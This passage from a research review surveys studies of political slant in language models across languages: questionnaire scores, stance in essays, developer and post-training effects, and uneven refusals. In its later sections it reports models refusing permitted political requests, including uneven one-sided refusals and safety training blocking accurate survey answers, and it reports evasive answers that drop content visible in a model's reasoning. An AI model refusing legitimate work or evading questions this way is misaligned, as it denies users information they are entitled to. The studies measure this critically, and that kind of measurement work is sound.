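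Labat and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training against harmful output may have made models' answers about discrimination and the environment consistent, while leaving answers about work and family freer to vary. Their results on the environment also look different from those of Weeber and colleagues, who found that it was one of the topics on which answers differed most between languages. Both results can be right, because a model may support environmental protection in every language but accept more of the specific proposals in German.

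| Study | Questions | Source of the translations | Prompt languages | Difference between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helwe and colleagues | Political Compass | Google Translate | 33 | 3.15 units from a model's average position |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Political Compass | Official versions | 14 | 16 to 53 of 91 pairs on the social axis |
| Weeber and colleagues | 239 voting-advice statements | Existing versions in each language | 5 | No significant overall difference from English |
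| Labat and colleagues | 24 survey questions | Human translators | 8 | From almost none to large, depending on the question |

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Durmus and colleagues tested whether questioning a model in a language moves its answers closer to those of the people who speak it, while Helwe and colleagues measured how far the answers move in any direction. A model can move three units on the map without getting closer to any population. Labat and colleagues examined each question separately, and large changes on individual questions can cancel out in an overall score.

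Weeber and colleagues compared five western European languages and Helwe and colleagues compared 33 from around the world, which explains part of the remaining gap but not all of it. A later study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), gave the Political Compass to five models in only English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5 still scored −5.7 on the economic axis in English and −0.9 in French, and its social score went from −3.9 to 0.3. The newer GPT-5.2 moved the other way, scoring 1.7 units further left in French than in English. GPT-3.5 was also among the six models in which Weeber and colleagues found few differences, so the questionnaire seems to matter at least as much as the language.

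The studies also disagree on whether models lean further left or right in English. Gurgurov and colleagues found English answers among the most left-wing. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used the same test on other models and found English answers slightly more conservative on economics than those in the other European languages it compared. It would be unwise to conclude from any of these studies that a particular language makes models more left-wing.

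### Forced choices and changes of wording

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024), the best-known objection to these tests, compared forced choices with free answers. Models that were not forced to choose often declined to give an opinion or argued for several. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B also landed in different places on the political compass when they answered freely. An answer that a model gives only because the prompt allows nothing else may be a poor guide to what users see. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) tests whether models take the same position in both formats. For example, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether euthanasia is acceptable should also support euthanasia when it writes about it freely.

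Small changes to the prompt can alter a model's answers even when it is forced to choose from set options. The most consistent model that Labat and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer to only 59% of the versions of a question on average. The figure rises to 77% if "agree" and "strongly agree" are counted as one answer, and "disagree" and "strongly disagree" as another. For the seven models they studied closely, knowing the order of the answer options helped to predict the answer about as much as knowing the language did, though language was the better predictor after a correction for there being 120 orders and only eight languages.

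Researchers usually address the effect of wording by varying it and averaging the results. If a change of wording pushes some answers left and others right, the errors should largely cancel over many prompts and statements. Weeber and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each wording and kept only the models that passed at least half of their consistency tests, which left six of the original 15. They also had the two retrained models write opinionated summaries on four topics, and the left-trained versions generally wrote the most left-wing text. This is reasonable evidence that the retraining changed more than which options the models chose. It is weaker evidence about the differences between languages, which they tested mainly with closed questions.

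Averaging works less well if a new wording pushes most answers the same way. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the Political Compass by machine-translating each version into German and back. In English, answers to the old and new statements had a correlation of 0.92, but the economic scores of four of the five models moved 0.9 to 2.5 units to the right. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so wording may not be the only cause. The comparison between languages changed too. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 was 2.1 units further right in Spanish than in English. After the rewording, that gap disappeared, and the other four models now appeared clearly further left in Spanish.

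However, 12 of the 13 clearest language differences remained when the researchers replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with new machine translations. GPT-3.5 also stayed well to the right in French after the rewording, though the economic gap fell from 4.8 units to 2.6. The pattern changed again with a different political test, from the website IDRlabs. A difference between two languages is therefore more trustworthy if it remains after changes to both the wording and the test, but few published differences have been checked both ways.

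A stable answer may also fail to predict how a model answers a more concrete question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire and found the usual lean to the left. He then showed leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote. Most agreed more with centrist parties than with the left, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties' recommendations its votes followed. That comparison included only eight models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

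Barmettler also put the referendums to the models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's own texts. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, and Mistral Large on 50%. In German, Mistral Large voted no on 83% of the referendums and xAI's Grok 4.20 on 94%, about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals. On the social axis of the Political Compass, answering no this often would have made both models look libertarian.

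### What the scores imply for translation

A model's position on the Political Compass does not show whether it translates political texts accurately, because the questionnaire asks for the model's own answer and a translation should convey the author's. Suppose a newsroom wants a Polish translation of a speech in which a politician argues that globalisation should serve humanity. A model that strongly disagrees with this on the questionnaire could still translate every word accurately, while a model at the exact centre of the map could weaken the demands in every speech it translates, whichever party the speech comes from.

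A model's questionnaire answers could still be related to its translation errors. A model that takes left-wing positions might soften left-wing and right-wing speeches to different degrees when translating them, and if its answers depend on the language, the softening might too. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models a questionnaire and a set of political texts to translate, then check whether the scores predict the errors. None of these studies did so. Barmettler's results are a reason for caution, because the questionnaire was a poor guide even to how models voted on referendums, and voting resembles answering a questionnaire much more than translating does.

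Helwe and colleagues used translation only to check that each model was proficient enough in the language to take the test. The model translated an English text into the language and back again, and passed if the result was close enough in meaning to the original. This check would detect a model that could barely write the language, but might not detect one that softened an accusation.

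## Political slant in free writing across languages

People are more likely to ask a chatbot to write an essay, a speech or a summary of an argument than to fill in a questionnaire. Any slant in these texts lies in which points the model includes and how forcefully it makes them. Researchers score the texts either by labelling the stance of each one or by comparing the responses to paired requests.

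### Labelling the stance of each text

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) labels stances on a large scale, using prompts based on those that real users had sent to chatbots. The researchers grouped the political prompts by subject, which gave 212 issues, such as AI regulation and gender-inclusive language. They also made 3,916 templates from users' requests for help with writing, removing the issue and any hint of an opinion but keeping the spelling mistakes. They combined each template with each issue in three framings, neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"), which produced about 2.5 million prompts. They sent 636,000 of these to eight models and collected five responses to each.

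An LLM judge gives each response one of six labels: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, or refusal. It often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a text in favour for one against.

The neutral framing shows which stance a model takes when the prompt doesn't ask for one. GPT-4o-mini had a usual stance on 180 of the 212 issues, meaning that at least half of its responses on the issue received the same label. The usual stance was positive or negative on 111 of these 180 issues. Some of these defaults are uncontroversial, such as writing against domestic violence. But the model also consistently favoured cutting carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree.

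For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. They subtracted the share against from the share in favour, giving a scale from −1 to 1. The models differed from Democratic voters by about 0.3 on average and from Republican voters by about 0.8. The models did not always match Democratic voters, who split almost evenly on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models wrote mostly against it (about −0.5).

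The slanted prompts are closer to translation, because the user has already chosen the stance. When asked for a favourable text, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote in favour on 167 issues, but on 77 of these it usually added unrequested opposing points. For texts against an issue, the figures were 197 and 86. The more often it wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.65). If translation worked the same way, a model would weaken mainly the speeches that go against its defaults. IssueBench doesn't test this, because its prompts are all in English and include no source text.

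### Comparing requests from opposite sides

The paired requests that Anthropic published in November 2025 cover nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on even-handedness, refusals and whether they acknowledged opposing views. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

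These rankings are rough, partly because Anthropic ran its own models with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and it agreed with the original grader on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's appendix, the graders' even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4, so its low score is the least certain.

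OpenAI's test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI uses GPT-5 to score each response separately from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced the most slant, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but that figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

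OpenAI's test, like Anthropic's, focuses on American politics. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same forms of slant appear in other regions, but it gives no scores for those regions.

A model can appear even-handed on paired requests and still have a strong default stance. For example, it might argue equally well for and against carbon cuts when asked to, but praise them whenever a user asks for a neutral article.

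### The same issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, adapted the IssueBench method to compare English and Chinese. They sorted 13,374 news articles by subject and chose 30 issues about China from American coverage and 30 about the United States from Chinese coverage. They combined these issues with 100 templates, which they translated by hand, and three framings. Across the two languages, this gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched human labels about equally well in English and Chinese, so the differences they found probably weren't caused by the judge being worse at Chinese.

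The table subtracts the percentage of responses against an issue from the percentage in favour.

| Model | Developer's country | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
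| Qwen3 | China | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models wrote much more favourably about the China-related issues in Chinese than in English. The Chinese models were almost as critical as the American ones in English. On the US-related issues, switching to Chinese made the American models more positive and the Chinese models more negative.

Lim and Röttger conclude that models favour China and disfavour the United States when prompted in Chinese, and do the opposite when prompted in English. The totals for the American models don't fit the conclusion about the United States. A text that favours a US-related issue also isn't always pro-American, because these issues include cooperation between China and Russia against the United States. The figures for individual issues are therefore easier to interpret than the totals. On US policy towards Taiwan, for instance, DeepSeek and Qwen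 were more critical in Chinese than in English.

To compare the effect of language with that of the developer's country, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of responses with label $i$ in two sets of texts, and $m_i$ is the average of the two, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

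The divergence is 0 if both sets have the same distribution of labels and 1 if they have no label in common. DeepSeek's shift on the China-related issues, from −18.0 to +23.2 in the table, corresponds to a divergence of about 0.08. Averaged over all issues, the divergence was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. Language mattered slightly more overall. It had the larger effect on texts about Xi Jinping's approach to governance and China's handling of COVID-19, while the developer's country had the larger effect on texts about American economic policy and influence in Latin America.

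### Neutral texts in 16 languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages on 14 topics. It measured where a model's neutral writing falls between its own arguments for and against.

Each model writes ten supporting, ten opposing and ten neutral texts on every topic in every language, for a total of 73,914 texts. The researchers build the prompts from short translated phrases. One English prompt is "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies". Replacing "supporting" with "against" or "regarding" changes the requested stance to opposed or neutral.

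Embedding models then convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. For each combination of model, language and topic, a simple classifier called a probe learns to tell the ten texts in favour from the ten against. It gives a neutral text with numbers $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-x \cdot \beta}} - 1$$

where $\beta$ holds the weights that the probe has learned. A score near 1 means that the text resembles the model's arguments in favour, and a score near −1 that it resembles the arguments against. The researchers put the scores from three embedding models on a common scale and average them over the ten neutral texts to get the neutral point.

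This method avoids defining the political centre in Thailand or Brazil, since each model supplies its own two extremes in each language. But those extremes can also differ between languages. In every language, the models hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it, and the gap was widest in English and German. If a model hedges one side heavily in a language, its neutral texts may get a different score there even if they say the same thing as in other languages.

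The scores are also unreliable for single texts. Their correlation with human ratings was about 0.34, while the correlation between two people's ratings of the same English texts was 0.64. Averages for whole topics matched human ratings better, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.77.

The next table gives neutral points for five topics, averaged over the 11 models. Zero is the average across all 16 languages for each topic, and positive numbers are closer to the case in favour.

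| Topic | English | German | Arabic | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.52 | +0.11 | +0.71 | −0.96 | +0.05 |
| Gender | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.45 | +0.43 | +0.43 | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Healthcare | −0.70 | +0.32 | −0.13 | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| Public transport | −0.23 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.81 |

No language leans the same way on every topic. English texts are relatively close to the case for democracy and to the case against immigration, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by shifting all English output in one direction. The researchers expected larger differences on topics that involve values than on technical ones, but found no clear sign of this. They also found no match between the slants and the values that people in different countries express in the World Values Survey, though 16 languages are too few to rule one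 out.

The models closely resembled one another. The average pattern of ten models correlated at 0.61 with that of the eleventh, and the researchers estimate that the correlation would be about 0.9 without sampling noise.

### How much the language explains

Amayuelas and colleagues report that language accounts for 62% of the systematic variation in neutral points and the model for 12%. Systematic variation means the differences between combinations of model, language and topic, and excludes the differences among the ten neutral texts within each combination. Those differences are far larger.

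| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation (%) | Share of all variation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including its interaction with topic | 62 | 7.4 |
| Topic | 26 | 3.1 |
| Model, including its interactions | 12 | 1.4 |
| Differences among texts with the same model, language and topic | – | 88.0 |

Language explains only 7.4% of the variation in slant, though that is about five times as much as the choice of model explains. Suppose someone picks a topic and two languages at random and compares one neutral text in each. If the variation is normally distributed and differences between models are ignored, the comparison will match the direction of the real difference between the languages only about 59% of the time, rising to about 74% with ten texts in each language. A reader could hardly notice the effect in one article, but a publisher that generated thousands in each language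 would end up with a consistent difference.

The researchers attribute most of the remaining 88% to the wording of the prompts. They repeated part of the test with settings that almost eliminate the random choice of words, and the figure hardly changed. The ten prompts in each combination differ in genre, subtopic and the word that sets the stance, but these three factors together explain only 6% of the variation among the ten texts. Some of the rest is probably measurement error, because the scores for single texts follow human ratings only loosely.

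The effect of language is also hard to separate from the effect of translation. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases once, and all 11 models received the same versions. If the Japanese phrase for one position sounds stronger than the English, all the models could shift together, which would look the same as a shared effect of language. Several phrases, such as "migration flows" and "urban mobility", are vague enough to make this a real concern.

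As a partial check, the researchers compared prompts that used different synonyms for the stance, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. A new translation would therefore have to move the neutral point much more than a new synonym does to explain the whole effect of language. Testing this would require a second, independent set of translations.

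### Topics on which models help one side more

Amayuelas and colleagues also treated the same texts as responses to paired requests, matching texts in favour with texts against. Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs using Anthropic's instructions and rated 14.5% of them uneven. The rate was between 25% and 40% for gender, immigration and climate change, and below 18% for each of the other 11 topics. In the uneven pairs, the text in favour was rated better 11.5 times as often as the text against. On gender, immigration and climate change, being in favour means supporting gender policies, migration and environmental policies, so the slant is broadly progressive.

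The overall rate of uneven pairs depends heavily on the judge. Among pairs graded by both judges, Gemini graded 14.1% as uneven and GPT-5.4-mini 2.8%. The researchers read 12 of the disagreements and agreed with Gemini in 11. In some of those pairs, the model being tested had listed the arguments against a position and then rebutted each one, which GPT-5.4-mini counted as doing what the user asked.

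Their figures suggest that switching to another model can nearly remove the gap between the sides, although they conclude that it doesn't. Aya Expanse helped the sides unevenly in 30.8% of pairs, compared with 1.2% for Mistral Large and 0.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini graded its own texts, but two other judges rated them about as highly. The effect of language is harder to avoid, since it accounted for at least 5% of the variation in every model and 12.6% in Solar Pro 3, the most sensitive.

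### Developers, post-training and language

A model's developer seems to have little effect on how the model writes about general political topics. Röttger and colleagues found that models from four developers wrote about most issues in very similar ways. The two clearest exceptions were China's internet restrictions and its political system, on which Alibaba's Qwen was less critical than the other models. The developer may therefore matter mostly when the topic is its own country.

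Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for such differences by asking 19 models to describe, rather than give opinions on, 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated how positively the writer seemed to view the person.

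Both the language and the developer's region affected the ratings. Prompts in English, French and Spanish produced relatively favourable descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism, while prompts in Russian produced a more critical view of the West. Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable than American models prompted in English to leaders from China, Russia, North Korea and the Soviet Union, and less favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Because this comparison changes both the language and the developer, it can't show how much each contributes. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some differences may come from the rating rather than the writing.

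If the developer matters, its influence could come through the original training text or through post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after post-training. They gave each model 79 short scenarios about a conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles so that neither was always the aggressor. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers and expressed the result as the logarithm of the odds, so 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a country, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

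Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China before post-training and +2.91 afterwards, which is odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training moved three of the four Chinese models towards China and all three Western models away from it. But a split at least as lopsided as six out of seven would arise by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

Even Qwen's preference shrank when the model explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering. Its score fell to +0.84, and it chose China about as often as the other country. The score of Google's Gemma 4 went from −1.01 to −4.65. The size of the forced-choice scores is therefore a poor predictor of what these models write. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the models may have had preferences before post-training that the test couldn't detect.

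Even before post-training, all seven models were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese, though most only slightly. Post-training increased this effect on average, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The differences between languages may therefore come partly from the original training text, which would help explain why models from different developers share them.

Language has a similar effect on how models answer direct questions about territorial disputes and wars. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, questioned nine models on 24 issues. Where the two sides spoke different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Switching the prompt's language changed their stance more often than adding opposing arguments or rewording the question did. DeepSeek was the only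 model that consistently supported the Chinese government, so language and developer both seem to matter.

In most of these tests, the instruction and the subject matter are in the same language. Bladon and Bent separated them when testing two models, which makes their experiment unusually relevant to translation. The table gives each model's score for China.

| Language of the scenario | Language of the question | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
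|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | −3.02 | +3.09 |
| English | Chinese | −1.09 | +2.40 |
| Chinese | English | −0.03 | +2.52 |
| Chinese | Chinese | −0.07 | +1.86 |

Mistral's slant depended most on the language of the scenario. With a Chinese scenario it was almost neutral, whatever the language of the question. For Qwen, the languages of the scenario and the question both had an effect. Mistral's English scores are uncertain because, with English prompts, it gave only about 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers. But someone who tests a translation model only with instructions and texts in the same language could easily misjudge which of the two caused a change in slant.

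### Replies to politicians' posts

The newest benchmark, WorldPOLL, uses 4,600 posts from X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, with 100 posts from the ruling side and 100 from the opposition in each country (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Side Are You On?*). A model answers five multiple-choice questions about its attitude to each post, writes a reply to the politician, and writes a comment for sharing the post. A judge model labels the reply and the comment as supporting, opposing, neutral or uncertain. The researchers count a stance only if it is reasonably consistent across these formats.

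GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 of the 100 posts from Russia's ruling side and opposed 17, while it supported 42 posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2. All nine models supported some posts from both sides in Ukraine, and most favoured Democrats' posts over Republicans'. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed anyone, which looks more like a general tendency to agree than a political position.

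Many of the stances were unstable. In a test with 2,000 posts, Gemma 3 12B gave sufficiently consistent multiple-choice answers for 1,460. Its reply and comment both matched those answers for only 714 of these posts. The judge also makes mistakes. Human annotators accepted its label for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments.

WorldPOLL is closer to translation than an essay prompt is, because the model has to read a particular politician's post. Like a questionnaire, though, it measures the model's own reaction. It doesn't test the effect of language, since the researchers machine-translated all the non-English posts into English. The scores for politicians who write in Russian or Arabic depend on how faithful those translations were. If the translation softened an attack on a rival, a model might support a post it would have opposed in the original.

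## Political questions that models decline to answer

A model that declines one side's requests more often than the other's is slanted, even if everything it writes is balanced. Comparing finished texts can't reveal this slant.

Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 pairs of requests for a short speech. One request in each pair asks for criticism of party A, and the other asks for the same criticism of party B.

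| | Criticises party B | Refuses to criticise party B |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises party A | 76 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Refuses to criticise party A | 14 pairs | 6 pairs |

The model refuses to criticise party A 20% of the time and party B 10% of the time. An evaluator who read only the 76 pairs in which the model wrote both speeches might find the speeches perfectly matched and would miss this difference in refusals.

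In 18 pairs the model refuses only one of the two requests, which is a one-sided refusal. Some of these will be chance differences between runs, but those should affect both parties about equally. McNemar's test checks whether they do. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of one-sided refusals in each direction, then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Here the result is $(14-4)^2/18 \approx 5.6$, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. If the split had been nine and nine, the model would have been just as inconsistent but not slanted towards either party.

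### Requests to criticise governments

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested ten models, eight of them American. It asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of requests about the five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

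AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write ones criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

The Board sent every prompt in English from Australia, where Thai law on insulting the king doesn't apply. The models may have been trying to protect protesters rather than governments, since they often cited the danger to the user when they advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country. Danger to the user would be a better reason to withhold a flyer than a limerick, but the headline figures combine the two. The gap also depended on the task, since the models declined to give opinions about both groups of governments at similar rates.

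### Refusals, evasions and official wording

The Board counted a limerick with no criticism in it as a refusal, because the model hadn't done what the user asked. Many refusal tests would count it as an answer. An outright refusal at least lets users know they need to look elsewhere. An evasive reply looks like an answer but leaves out the point of the question, and an officially worded reply answers the question in a government's own terms. A single reply can do both. A Chinese model asked about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".

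In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking most models each question 100 times. When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. Pan and Xu counted short replies with phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know" as refusals, so the rates include some admissions of ignorance.

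Completely wrong answers made up about 22% of DeepSeek's responses, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Some disputed the question, some avoided it and some were invented. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. The GPT models' errors show that such answers aren't always censorship. But DeepSeek was one of the two newest models tested, so a general lack of knowledge seems unlikely to explain its higher rate.

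All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. The difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, so a user who switched to English would avoid only some of the refusals.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for evasion by comparing DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes out before answering. They asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. The model gave no answer on only 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none of them appeared in the answer. This didn't happen with any of 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

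A refusal rate would have counted only the 12 blocked topics. The figure of 72 is rough, because an answer that discussed a protest without using the archive's words for it would count as evasive, while one that repeated those words and then gave the official account would not. Twenty comparison topics are also too few to show that ordinary subjects are unaffected. If 11.1% of ordinary subjects had the same problem, a sample of 20 would still contain no cases about one time in ten.

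Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency" and "facts" often appeared in the reply but not in R1's answer, and the researchers interpret this as suppression. But the missing words also included "comment", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", so the second model may have been giving feedback on the reasoning.

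### Scoring agreement with the official position

Some tests combine refusals and official wording in one score. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and Traditional Chinese. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid phrases such as "province of China". Refusals also failed. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the benchmark uses Taiwan's position in the dispute as its standard. An answer that only described both governments' claims could therefore fail.

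| Model | Passes in Chinese (of 10) | Passes in English (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

Qwen3 Max called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in some answers, and the service returned an error for other questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?" The score does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure, although a user would know that something was missing only when they saw an error.

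Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models treated the languages differently, but the published scores differ for only 12, most of them by one or two questions. Three Chinese models did worse in English, which Ko suggests could be deliberate propaganda for foreign readers, but two of those gaps are only one question wide. Only DeepSeek Chat's gap is significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.046), and that result comes from an approximation that is unreliable for so few cases. The exact version of the test gives p = 0.125.

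The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, found the opposite language pattern in a September 2025 evaluation of how often models' answers agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these as the American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese.

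NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, reports a wider gap between Chinese and English for a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Both results are evidence against the idea that Chinese developers reserve the official line for English speakers. They don't show how often the models refused, because a model can repeat a talking point while still answering the question.

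### Swapping the countries in a scenario

When a model refuses questions about China and Britain at different rates, the cause is hard to identify because the questions differ in more than the country. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) avoids this problem by changing only the countries' names. Its 61 scenarios describe violations of international law. In one, a country's armed forces bomb an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant. The model is asked to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or defend one of the two countries. It then receives the same task with the countries' roles reversed.

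The test is in English and covers seven models with downloadable weights. The next table gives refusals for countries in conflict or political tension, based on 600 pairs per model. The middle column can be calculated from the other two, because a pair with two refusals adds two to the total.

| Model | Responses refused (%) | Pairs with both refused (%) | Pairs with only one refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
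| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2 | 13.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1 | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3 | 16.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6 | 4.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refuses twice as often as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, so it looks worse on an ordinary refusal test. But when it refuses, it usually refuses both versions of a scenario. Among scenarios where the model refuses at least one version, Qwen3.5-397B refuses just one version about 73% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-OSS-120B. The table counts only full refusals, so in some of the Qwen models' one-sided refusals, the model may have partly refused the other version too.

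Some of the unevenness has an innocent explanation. A model might accept a scenario in which one country attacks another but dismiss the reverse as false because the reverse doesn't match what the model has learned about the real conflict. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the facts of only one version in 22.3% of pairs. This share rose to 27.8% when the researchers moved the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year the training data covered. When they told the models to assume the stated facts were accurate, both Qwen models and MiniMax treated the countries more evenly.

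The two Qwen models were especially uneven in scenarios involving China. Implausibility doesn't easily explain this, since the other models had presumably learned much the same history and showed little of this pattern. Also, 56 of the 260 one-sided rejections across all the models were about status rather than facts, because they disputed whether a country was a state.

### Survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa

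Models also avoid questions about social values. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models survey questions that people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa had answered. The models had to answer on a scale, for example by rating how acceptable something is. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the questions on sensitive topics, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

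ALLaM, a model built specifically for Arabic, had the widest gap, at 37.6 percentage points, while GPT-5 had almost none. Refusal rates also varied by country, although the questions were the same. They were highest for Palestine, at 35.2%, even though the models' answers about Palestinians were the most accurate for any country.

Whether models refused more in English or the local language (Arabic, Persian or Turkish) depended on how the researchers framed the question. Switching from English to the local language reduced refusals overall when they asked models to imagine being from a country, but increased them when they asked how an average person from that country would respond.

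Zahraei and colleagues argue that safety training blocks answers that the models could have given accurately. Their clearest evidence comes from OLMo 32B. Over three stages of training, its refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7%, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate.

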